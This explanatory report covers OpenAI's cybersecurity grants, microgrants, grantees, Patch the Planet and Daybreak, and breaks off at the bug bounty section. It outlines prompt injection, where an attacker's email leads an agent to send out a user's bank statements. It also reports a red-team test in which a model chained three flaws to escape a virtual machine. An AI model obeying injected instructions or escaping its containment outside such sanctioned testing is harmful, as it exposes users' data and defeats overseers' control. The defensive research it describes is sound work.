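# OpenAI's March 2025 expansion of its Cybersecurity Grant Program, with microgrants and larger bug bounties

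## The 2023 grant program and the March 2025 announcement

On March 26, 2025, OpenAI expanded its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which funds outside work on defensive uses of AI in security and on the security of AI. The announcement, *Security on the Path to AGI*, named five priority areas for new applications and introduced microgrants, which are API credits for quickly prototyping a security idea or experiment. OpenAI also raised the top payment in its bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000.

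AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) describes it as AI with roughly human intelligence that is not limited to one specialty. API credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which lets developers' software send requests to them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), a grantee cannot transfer, exchange or sell credits, or redeem them for cash. A university lab can therefore use them to run experiments on OpenAI's models, but not to pay a student. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately, giving the company time to fix them before attackers learn of them. OpenAI launched its bug bounty program in April 2023.

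An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing or running code, as well as producing text. Agents are especially exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the night's emails. An email from an attacker leads the agent to look up the user's bank statements and send them on. The attacker doesn't need to break into the mailbox because the user has already let the agent read it. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported OpenAI's view that such attacks may never be fully solved.

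### The launch in June 2023

OpenAI launched the $1 million grant program on June 1, 2023. The program's terms and WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2023), a news report from the following day, both give that date. OpenAI said it would award grants in increments of $10,000, as API credits, direct funding or equivalents, and would consider applications as they came in.

OpenAI stated three aims for the program. The first was to empower defenders by ensuring that the newest AI capabilities "benefit defenders first and most". The second was to measure capabilities by developing ways to quantify how good AI models are at cybersecurity. The third was to elevate discourse by encouraging more careful discussion of AI and security. Measurement is the easiest aim to check, because it only requires finding out whether a benchmark exists. It is much harder to establish whether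 defenders benefit "first and most", because that depends on what attackers gain from the same models.

OpenAI supported these aims by arguing that defenders can coordinate towards the common goal of keeping people safe. It granted that attackers may face fewer constraints, but considered this coordination more valuable. OpenAI was responding to a common saying in security that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once. A company with ten thousand machines, for example, has to keep all of them patched, while an intruder needs only one that the company missed.

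OpenAI offered no evidence for that ranking, but one version of the argument is sensible. An attacker with a new trick has reason to keep it secret, since defenders will block it once they know of it. A defender usually loses little by giving a tool away, so one grant can help thousands of organizations that never applied. This fits the launch conditions, under which OpenAI wanted every project to aim at "maximal public benefit and sharing" and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for it. But attackers coordinate too, which weakens the argument. Criminal groups trade tools and stolen access, and they can download a public tool as easily as anyone else.

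OpenAI also excluded offensive-security projects "at this time", and its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* repeats the exclusion. Whether a project counts as offensive depends more on its purpose than its technique, because both repairing and exploiting a flaw in source code start with finding it. OpenAI made a similar point in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), noting that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone patching software or someone planning to attack it.

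ITPro wrote in March 2025 that the funded projects looked at both offensive and defensive measures. OpenAI did not say so in its post, and its rules exclude offensive projects. The confusion may come from red teaming, in which friendly testers stage attacks to find weaknesses. OpenAI had funded some work on automating red teaming, as it described in *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024).

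To show applicants what it had in mind, OpenAI listed sixteen project ideas. They included:

- sorting security incidents automatically by urgency
- detecting social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving up access
- patching vulnerabilities without human effort
- building honeypots, decoy systems that draw in intruders so that defenders can study them
- moving code into memory-safe languages, which rule out a common class of flaw

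Nearly all sixteen items on the list treat AI as a tool for protecting ordinary software and networks. The clearest exception is confidential computing for GPUs, which protects data while the chips that run AI models are processing it. Prompt injection is not on the list. By March 2025, OpenAI was giving more attention to AI systems as targets. It listed prompt injection first among the subjects it had learned about through the grants, and two of its five new priority areas, model privacy and agent security, concern protecting AI systems.

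The program's legal terms allow OpenAI to accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion and to use a grantee's name, project title and a short description in its promotional material. Grantees keep the intellectual property in their proposals. They may spend a grant only on the approved project, and they must disclose related research and any third-party funding. The terms do not require OpenAI to publish a list of grantees, the size of their awards or the reasons for its choices. The public record of the program consists mostly of totals and examples that OpenAI selected.

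### Applications and awards up to March 2025

OpenAI reported in its March 2025 post that it had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 research initiatives. It called the program two years old, though slightly under 22 months had passed since the launch. Naraine's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* and ITPro's article both repeat the figure of 28, but they report on OpenAI's announcement and do not independently confirm it.

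OpenAI funded 28 of more than a thousand applications, or less than 2.8%. This low rate is weak evidence of how demanding the reviewers were. The program was open to adults in most countries, with no deadline and no stated academic or professional requirement, and calls of that kind tend to attract many proposals with little chance. The current form also invites applicants to resubmit revised proposals in full, so one project may count more than once.

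Interest seems to have held up after the launch. OpenAI had received over 600 applications by June 20, 2024, a little more than a year in, and the total passed a thousand within the next nine months. Both figures are minimums, so the pace is approximate. On the undated application form, OpenAI refers to "thousands of applications in previous rounds". Either a large number of people applied after March 2025 or one of the two descriptions is imprecise. The 2.8% ceiling applies only to March 2025 and may not hold for later rounds.

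OpenAI did not say how much money the 28 initiatives had received. An upper limit on the average follows if one assumes that spending stayed within the original fund:

$1,000,000 ÷ 28 ≈ $35,700

So the average award was under about $36,000. If each initiative received at least one $10,000 increment, the average was at least $10,000. These figures are inferred from the launch terms, because OpenAI has not published an average. The average could be higher if OpenAI added to the fund before March 2025 without announcing it. It is also unknown how much individual grants varied and how they were split between cash and credits, which matters to researchers who have salaries to pay.

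Tax records do not settle the question. OpenAI's nonprofit arm must list its grants of more than $5,000 to American organizations. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists 13, about half of them for experiments in giving the public a say in how AI behaves. Its 2024 return lists 22, most of them for research on keeping very capable AI systems aligned with human intentions. None is labeled as a cybersecurity grant. The most likely explanation is that the operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, made the awards, since the program's terms name it and the nonprofit would not list another entity's grants as its own.

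The grants listed in the 2024 return are still useful for comparison. The smallest was $50,000, and several were above $500,000. If the inference about the $1 million fund is right, the average cybersecurity award was smaller than any of these. OpenAI may have kept the awards small deliberately, since it tells applicants on the application form that a small, well-executed project tends to have more impact than a large one "spread thin".

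In February 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through the grant program, ten times the original fund. In September 2026, it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a separate $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support for people who defend essential services.

### OpenAI's reasons and its other security measures

OpenAI justified the 2025 changes partly by saying that it expects its adversaries to become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as it gets closer to AGI. It also said that more than 400 million people used its products every week, and that it had an obligation to safeguard the data they entrusted to it. It added that its responsibility for security had grown in proportion to its models' abilities, which had advanced markedly in six months.

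OpenAI gave no figures to support its forecast, and the only specific attack it mentioned was a recent spear-phishing campaign, in which attackers sent deceptive messages to its employees. The forecast is still reasonable, since a more valuable target usually draws more capable attackers. The number of users is a stronger reason, but it supports the bug bounty better than the grants. ChatGPT users benefit directly when an outsider finds a vulnerability in ChatGPT, while a grant for better patching tools helps anyone who runs the patched software, even if they have never used an OpenAI product.

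Much of the post described other security work. OpenAI said its AI agents were helping its security staff detect and respond to threats, alongside conventional methods. SpecterOps, a security company, was running continuous red-team exercises against OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI was also working with academic, government and commercial labs to make its models better at finding and patching flaws in code. It had already found vulnerabilities in open-source software and planned to disclose them to those responsible for the software. It was building a common system to monitor its agents' actions in real time and enforce limits on them. These agents included Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf. For Stargate, its data-center project, it promised hardware-backed security, physical safeguards and a zero-trust design, which verifies every user and machine,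 including those already inside the network.

Only part of what OpenAI announced supports outside research. Grants and microgrants go to outsiders for work that OpenAI expects them to share with the public. The bug bounty also pays outsiders, but for finding flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure and products, so the company and its users benefit first. SpecterOps is an outside firm that tests OpenAI's security. Threat detection, agent monitoring and the protection of Stargate are operating costs that OpenAI would have even without the grant program.

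The only sums in the post are the old and new maximum bounties. OpenAI gave no budget for the wider grant program, no size for a microgrant and no figure for its internal security spending. Outsiders therefore have little basis for comparing these outlays, and they cannot work out from the announcement alone how much new money it meant for independent researchers. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised the top bounty again, to nearly $172,000.

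## What the grants pay for and how microgrants work

OpenAI described each of its five priority areas in one line and gave no sample projects, so the projects below are illustrations of work that would fit.

Software patching means using AI to find and repair vulnerabilities. A team could collect a hundred known flaws in open-source programs and have a model write a fix for each. The team would then run each program's own tests to check that the fix breaks nothing, and repeat the original attack to check that it no longer works.

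Model privacy is about the unintended exposure of private training data. A language model sometimes repeats passages from its training text, which is a serious problem if a hospital trained it on patients' letters. To test a proposed defense, researchers could add invented patient records to the training data, question the trained model as an attacker would, and count how many records it reveals with and without the defense.

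Under detection and response, OpenAI wants better defenses against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay inside a network for weeks or months. They are hard to catch because each step, such as a late login or a small file transfer, looks ordinary. Researchers could give a model several months of activity logs that contain a staged intrusion, then measure how early it connected the steps and how many innocent employees it flagged.

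Security integration means making AI work accurately and reliably with existing security tools. For example, an analyst might ask in plain English which machines contacted a suspicious address last week, and a model might turn the question into a query for the company's log-search software. A faulty query may return an empty list, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that no machines contacted the address. A project could measure how often this happens and build a check that catches faulty queries.

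The last area, agentic security, covers how well AI agents resist sophisticated attacks. A team could give an email agent a test inbox, hide instructions in some of the messages, and compare how often the agent follows them under different defenses.

### How much the scope widened

OpenAI said it was now seeking "a wider range of projects", but its 2023 list already covered much of that range. The list included automatic patching, better patch scheduling and finding flaws in source code, as well as incident triage, forensics and malware signatures, which are all part of detection and response. Security integration has no exact counterpart on the list, though many of the earlier ideas would have involved connecting a model to a security tool. The new element is therefore the attention to whether that connection is reliable.

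Model privacy and agent security are the new topics. In the 2023 list, OpenAI mentioned agents only when asking people to collect training data for defensive ones.

But OpenAI had been funding both subjects before it advertised them. By June 2024, it was supporting a Berkeley lab's work on prompt injection and a Dartmouth lab's work on attacks that reconstruct private training data. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had invited grant applications on ways to protect AI systems. It suggested, among other measures, keeping model weights encrypted until they are used. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission.

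The program's stated scope therefore widened more than its actual scope. The change still matters because researchers decide what to propose partly from what a funder advertises. Someone with an idea for protecting agents would have found little encouragement in the 2023 list. Honeypots, compliance checks and help for ordinary users lost prominence because they are not among the five priorities, though OpenAI did not rule them out.

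OpenAI shifted the program's emphasis again in 2026. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for grant seekers, reproduces a February 5 note in which OpenAI said it was "evolving" the program to focus on large-scale deployment of its models for cyber defense. This focus is closer to the 2023 list than to the two subjects added in 2025. It is unclear from the note whether the five priorities still apply.

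### What is new about microgrants

The program already offered credits as a form of payment, and microgrants added a separate, credit-only award for quick first experiments. The name suggests they are smaller than the program's original $10,000 increments, but OpenAI has not said so.

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the size of a microgrant, the number of awards or a deadline. The application form does not use the word "microgrant". Applicants choose between a full research grant and "just API credits", and the credits-only option is presumably how to request a microgrant. Grantable gives a range of $10,000 to $1 million for the whole program, but those figures match the 2023 grant increment and the entire original fund, so they do not show how large a microgrant is.

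A better comparison is OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, a separate scheme for research on the responsible deployment of AI and its effects on society. It offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and may take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so a researcher who just misses a review could wait about four months. The program covers misuse and model robustness, so some security researchers could apply to either scheme.

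Microgrants should be faster because the Cybersecurity Grant Program has no quarterly cycle. However, OpenAI used the word "quickly" to describe the prototyping, and it has set no time limit for its own decisions. OpenAI also subsidizes defenders' use of its 2026 cybersecurity models and products, but the application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states no award size and guarantees neither funding nor a timeline.

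### From proposal to award

Applicants fill in the same form whether they want a full grant or only credits. OpenAI asks for a one-sentence description, a problem statement of up to 200 words, and a plain-text proposal of up to 3,000 words. Applicants explain who will do the work, which AI models they want to use, whether they will create new datasets, and how others will get the results. They also provide dated milestones and a budget that shows what they could do with different amounts of money. OpenAI particularly welcomes data on where current models fall short in security work.

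Applying takes a lot of preparation for a small award of unknown size. A proposal can be shorter than the word limit, but OpenAI has not said how much detail it expects from someone who wants credits for a week's experiment.

OpenAI contacts very promising teams, sometimes before it has money for them. It warns that it cannot reply to everyone, so an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell a rejection from a delay.

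Applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals, but this gives them limited protection. On the form they acknowledge that OpenAI may develop or fund similar or identical projects, and under the program's terms they should not send anything confidential. Without this acknowledgment, OpenAI might face disputes over who had an idea first, because some of the more than a thousand applications are likely to resemble work its staff had already begun. The risk falls on applicants whose main asset is an unpublished idea. They can reduce it by publishing the idea before they apply, which also suits the program because it favors projects with a clear plan for public sharing.

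A lab that finishes under budget cannot spend the rest of its grant on an unrelated idea or pass it to another lab. OpenAI may publicize the project, but grantees need written approval to use OpenAI's name except to say that they won an award. OpenAI can end the arrangement immediately if it decides that a grantee's participation exposes anyone to harm or legal liability. Grantees pay any tax due. If a tax authority counted credits as income, an individual would have to pay the tax with other money, because the credits cannot be exchanged for cash.

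### What $10,000 in credits buys

The email experiment gives a sense of scale. OpenAI charges by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Suppose each run takes the agent 20 steps, and at each step the model rereads the task so far, about 10,000 tokens on average, and writes 500 new ones. One run then uses 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list as of November 2026, gives standard rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model. The cost of a run is:

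(0.2 × $8) + (0.01 × $40) = $2.00

At that price, $10,000 pays for 5,000 runs. A team could use them to test 100 attacks against an undefended agent and four defended versions, repeating each combination ten times because the model's responses vary. The table also shows this calculation for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and for GPT-6-Cyber, a model specialized for security that OpenAI offers only to customers with trusted access.

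| Model | Input cost per run | Output cost per run | Total per run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 20,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.60 | $0.40 | $2.00 | 5,000 |
| GPT-6-Cyber | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 2,000 |

Reusing stored text makes each run cheaper. Most of the input in this experiment is text the model has already read, and OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens when Astra reuses stored text. If 180,000 of the 200,000 input tokens qualify, and the team pays the $10 rate to store the other 20,000 for half an hour, a run costs about $0.67. The same credits cover nearly 15,000 runs at that price.

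Even the Researcher Access Program's maximum of $1,000 pays for 500 Astra runs at the standard rate, enough to try each of the 100 attacks once against each of the five versions. An award well below $10,000 could therefore support a pilot study, though not one precise enough to distinguish between two defenses of similar quality.

### Arguments for and against paying in credits

Credits fill a gap in many academic budgets. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that 85% of respondents to a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. According to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), research grants rarely allow for spending on AI services through an API, even though such services serve the same purpose as computing equipment.

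Credits are probably also cheap for OpenAI to give, although this is an inference, since the company does not publish what it spends to run its models. If its prices exceed its running costs, $10,000 in credits costs it less than $10,000 in cash, and unused credits cost it almost nothing. It could then afford to back more ideas that may fail.

Speed is a less certain advantage, because a university may have to approve the use of an outside AI service before its staff can spend an award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program but not the Cybersecurity Grant Program. Seven reported no measure of whether recipients used their awards or what came of them. Lavinda also followed their own award at an American university whose policy required staff to consult its technology office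 even about free AI products. Eighteen days after submitting a request, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket. This single case doesn't establish how common such delays are, but it shows that recipients may not be able to start work soon after the funder approves an award.

A more serious objection is that credits tie research to the funder's models. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) compared how AI was paid for and used in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers that acknowledged credits from technology companies were less likely to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and no more likely to use or build on AI overall. By contrast, donated hardware and time on public supercomputers were associated with more building on models and more use of open ones.

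These are correlations, and researchers who already prefer closed models may be more likely to apply for credits. It is still plausible that credits influence which models researchers use, since OpenAI's credits can't be used on other companies' platforms. This hardly matters for research on the security of ChatGPT or its agents, but it matters more for a general patching tool, where a team with cash could compare several companies' models and choose the best or cheapest.

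Dependence on the funder's platform also makes results harder to repeat. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that a model's behavior through an API can depend on safety filters, on which version the provider sends a request to and on when it retires old versions, none of which the user controls. If one team finds that a defense stops 90% of attacks and OpenAI then changes a filter, a second team may get a different figure even if neither made a mistake. Filters can also block the experiment itself. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work. Partly to reduce that problem, it began Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified defenders fewer restrictions.

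Some research needs a model's weights, but API credits only let researchers send text to the model and receive text back, while the weights stay on OpenAI's servers. This limits research on model privacy more than the other four priority areas. The hospital experiment requires researchers to train a model on records they have planted. OpenAI used to sell a limited form of this, called fine-tuning, in which customers train an existing model further on their own data, but its price list now describes the service as closed to new users. A new grantee would have to train an open-weight model on other hardware, which OpenAI's credits cannot pay for.

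Credits also don't pay salaries. In the email experiment, someone still has to invent the attacks, build the test inbox and check whether the agent leaked anything. Credits can now replace part of that labor, since the latest models write code and, as OpenAI said in 2026, can work on complex tasks for hours or days without help. A salaried professor with a free month may need nothing more. A doctoral student without funding, or an independent researcher who lives on contract work, would need a full grant that includes cash. OpenAI has not described how a successful microgrant could lead to one.

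## Who received grants and what their work produced

OpenAI named twelve recipients of its cybersecurity grants in two announcements, eight in June 2024 and four in April 2026. It does not appear to have published a list of the awards made in between, and there seems to be no public record of who received a microgrant. The most detailed results come from Trail of Bits, a security research firm that received credits in 2026, but it is unclear how much the grant contributed to them.

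### The first eight grantees

OpenAI named these eight grantees nine months before the March 2025 expansion, so their awards were not a result of it:

- Wagner Lab, University of California, Berkeley: defenses against prompt injection
- Coguard, a company: using AI to find unsafe software settings
- Mithril Security, a company: running AI models without exposing customers' data to the provider
- Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual: AI training and free tools for investigators and students
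- Breuer Lab, Dartmouth: defenses against attacks that reconstruct private training data
- Boston University: improving language models' ability to find and fix flaws in code
- University of California, Santa Cruz: AI agents that respond to network intruders
- MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory: automating red teaming

OpenAI described these as "a few" of its projects. It had funded 28 by March 2025 and did not identify 20 of them in either post.

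Two of the eight had finished work to show. Mithril had built a proof of concept that addresses a common privacy problem. A hospital that sends patient notes to an AI provider, for example, normally has to trust the provider's administrators not to read them. Mithril's design runs the model inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of the machine that even administrators cannot look into. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can help a customer check what software the machine is running. Mithril published its code and a paper on the design.

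Bernadett-Shapiro had created a workshop on using AI for investigations based on public information, along with a starter kit of free tools. The training reached students of intelligence at Johns Hopkins University and people who investigate atrocity crimes. OpenAI did not say how many people took part.

OpenAI described the other six projects mostly by their aims and gave no measurements for any. For example, Adam Breuer's lab at Dartmouth was trying to stop attackers from reconstructing training data without making the model less accurate or slower to train. Such defenses usually have both drawbacks, so a convincing test would measure accuracy and training time as well as how much data an attacker recovers.

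The Santa Cruz group, led by Alvaro Cardenas, planned to compare two kinds of autonomous defender. One uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT, and the other uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial and error guided by a reward. An agent that has practiced on thousands of simulated break-ins may respond well on a familiar network but badly on a new one. A foundation model has had less of this practice but can reason about an unfamiliar alert. The group also wanted to know whether the two work better together.

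Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly at MIT had a model plan an attack step, carry it out and report what happened before planning the next one. They were also trying agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants search for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. These challenges are easy to score because the agent either finds the hidden answer or doesn't.

In March 2025, OpenAI said the grants had given it "critical insights" into prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defense. These subjects roughly match the work at Berkeley, Boston and Santa Cruz, but OpenAI did not describe the insights or name a product it had changed as a result. Later papers from these labs do not prove the program's influence, since university groups often have several funders. A paper that acknowledges the grant would be better evidence.

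OpenAI was also giving many security workers free ChatGPT Plus accounts. It said defenders commonly used ChatGPT to put log entries into plain language, write code for investigations and summarize incidents under time pressure. In June 2024, it extended the offer to its plans for teams and large organizations, beginning with the Research and Education Network for Uganda. This support paid for defenders to use AI in their daily work and didn't require a research question. Paying for this kind of use became OpenAI's main approach two years later.

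### The $10 million for experienced teams

In February 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The program had no such requirement when it launched in 2023, so researchers without that record could apply.

A good argument for the condition is that when a model can produce hundreds of possible flaws in a day, people who can tell which ones are real and get them fixed are scarce. An experienced team can also start immediately. The drawback is that such teams might have done much of the work anyway, so each award may change less. Socket, one of the first recipients, says on its website that it has raised $60 million at a valuation of $1 billion, so a few hundred thousand dollars in credits would matter far less to it than to an independent researcher.

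The credits came alongside Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that reduces the refusals verified defenders can face when doing legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the program's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model that can also look for malware and vulnerabilities in compiled programs without their source code.

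OpenAI said it wanted to give access by clear criteria because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still chooses the grant winners centrally. This is harder to avoid with a limited fund, but it means a verified defender can be allowed to use a model and be unable to afford it.

On April 16, 2026, OpenAI named Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients of the $10 million in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*. It did not say how much each would get. The same post lists Bank of America, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and other large organizations as supporters of Trusted Access, not as grantees.

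### What Socket, Semgrep and Calif report

Socket looks for malicious packages. Packages are ready-made code that developers download from public registries and build into their own software. An attacker who tampers with a popular package can reach everyone who installs the altered version. Socket uses OpenAI's models to examine the code, behavior and publishing history of each new package soon after it appears.

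Socket's main example in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026) is an attack that compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Socket says it identified the malicious package within six minutes of publication. Speed matters because other projects may install a new version automatically. But Socket reported this on the day OpenAI announced the award, so it is evidence of what Socket's system could do before the grant. Socket also wants to use OpenAI's models to improve its small, targeted fixes for known flaws in packages.

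Semgrep sells tools that search source code for vulnerabilities by combining fixed rules with AI. In a company statement, Semgrep (2026) says this combination finds up to eight times as many real flaws as language models alone, with half as many false alarms. The company did not describe the test behind these figures, and "up to" means typical gains may be much smaller.

Semgrep also reports that users agreed with 95% of its decisions about which findings deserve attention, across more than six million findings. Agreement is weaker evidence than measured accuracy, because a busy developer may accept a decision without checking it. Semgrep published these figures a day after OpenAI named it as a grant recipient, so the grant could not have had much effect on them. Semgrep expects the stronger models to help most with flaws that an attacker could exploit only through a long chain of connected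 code, which is hard for a fixed rule to follow.

Calif pairs AI models with human vulnerability researchers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Calif's researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find several flaws in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaws let someone with an ordinary account gain greater control of the machine, and Calif confirmed them by building working attacks. This result is more concrete than a product statistic because FreeBSD's developers can check each flaw. OpenAI did not say whether Calif used its grant for this work. The post's count of 34 FreeBSD vulnerabilities comes from a broader campaign in which OpenAI's own researchers confirmed the findings.

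### Trail of Bits and Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a joint effort to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. The volunteers and small teams who maintain such software were already receiving more AI-generated bug reports than they could handle, so the two companies had the model's reports go through a security engineer before reaching the maintainers.

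The engineer and the maintainers first agree on which parts of the code need attention. The engineer then uses OpenAI's models to search for flaws, reproduces each finding, removes duplicates and corrects the model's severity ratings. The ratings need correcting because models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The engineer also writes fixes where the maintainers want them, and the maintainers decide what to accept.

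In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, including the Python language and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. It submitted 64 sets of proposed changes and filed 51 public reports of problems. Maintainers had already accepted 37 of its patches, though some of these added tests or improved a project's tools rather than repairing vulnerabilities.

Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication. One of them could make the library answer a login request from the wrong website. The maintainers wrote and adopted all eight fixes themselves within hours, so Trail of Bits' main contribution was a set of reports good enough to act on.

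The engineers also used GPT-5.5-Cyber to fuzz zlib, a common data-compression library. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Given a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, the model set up a complete testing system in less than a day, including a way to push the library into states that earlier tests had not reached. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. This was not a timed comparison, but even if the estimate is far off, the model would still have saved substantial time.

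Another method, differential testing, gives the same input to two programs that implement the same standard. If their outputs differ, at least one may contain a bug. Engineers have long known the method, but connecting the programs takes tedious custom code. Codex wrote that code, and the tests uncovered an issue in pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library.

By November 2026, Trail of Bits had 72 codebases under review. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives the following totals:

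| Status | Issues | Share of reported issues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch submitted but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the 679 patches that Trail of Bits had written, which is a good sign of their quality. Some of the remaining 207 may have been waiting for review. But two-thirds of the issues still had no patch, which supports the firm's view that finding bugs is now the easy part. The totals do not show how serious the issues were, and one dangerous flaw in a popular encryption library could matter more than a hundred minor errors.

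Comments from maintainers are favorable. One said Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had undergone a security audit the previous year and received countless AI-generated reports. Trail of Bits selected these comments, so they probably reflect its better engagements. The complaint about other AI-generated reports still helps explain why human review was worth paying for.

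Trail of Bits also asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use to limit what an agent can reach. The model escaped three times. In the last escape, it found three previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. These escapes give developers reason to reconsider relying on a virtual machine alone to contain a highly capable agent.

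The grant program's contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI presented Patch the Planet as part of Daybreak, its 2026 line of cybersecurity models and products, and neither company said in its announcement that the $10 million had paid for it. Trail of Bits had also committed its entire security research staff to the initial effort. The results are good evidence that skilled engineers with advanced models can repair a lot of software, but they do not show how much the credits added.

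### Subsidized access to Daybreak

OpenAI moved much further from research toward everyday defense in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders initiative at a meeting of 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use OpenAI's general models for common security work, while Daybreak Red offers specialized models for more sensitive tasks, such as confirming that a vulnerability is exploitable. OpenAI said 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak when it announced the subsidy.

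The subsidy is for organizations with limited security resources, starting in the United States. OpenAI gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. It wanted recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. It also began a training pilot for water-system and public-sector staff with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information and other defenses among American public bodies.

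Training may matter as much as the discount, because a small water utility may have no one who can judge whether a model has found a real flaw, and a bad fix could interrupt the supply. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems. It says the teams that used this help developed patches and confirmed fixes while the systems kept running. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

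A week after the announcement, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, while Daybreak Red would remain at full price. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes the initiative as a pledge to spend $1 billion, but OpenAI has not explained how it values discounts. If it counts them at list price, its actual costs could be much lower than $1 billion.

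On December 1, 2026, OpenAI added an offer for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI will fund up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000 to use certain Daybreak models through Amazon's platform, so the full amount would cover 500 customers. The credits expire on March 31, 2027, which gives recipients four months at most. That suits an organization whose security team is ready to begin, but it is very short for one that still has to hire or train people.

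A research grantee proposes a project, may spend the award only on that project and should plan to share the results. An applicant for OpenAI's subsidized Daybreak credits instead explains what the organization protects and how access would help it find and fix vulnerabilities. A utility that repairs its own control software protects its customers, but it has little reason to publish what it learned and may have good reasons not to. Successful research can help people far beyond the grantee. Subsidized access helps fewer people, but its benefit is more certain and should be easier to evaluate if OpenAI reports how many serious flaws recipients fix.

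The original grant program still appears to accept applications, since OpenAI's form was online in July 2026. *Open AI*, a listing of the program by the Israeli university Technion, gives the date December 31, 2026, but OpenAI has not announced a closing date. Newcomers' prospects are less clear, because the form still invites new research ideas but all four recipients OpenAI named in 2026 were established security companies.

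## The security bug bounty and its higher maximum

Unlike a grant, OpenAI's bug bounty pays only after someone has found a flaw and the company has accepted it as real. A year after OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, the average award was about $591, and there appears to be no public report that anyone has received the full amount. OpenAI did not announce a broad increase in its ordinary rewards until November 2026.

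### How a report becomes a payment

Researchers send their reports through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations. OpenAI (2023) said in *Announcing OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program* that Bugcrowd would manage submissions and rewards.

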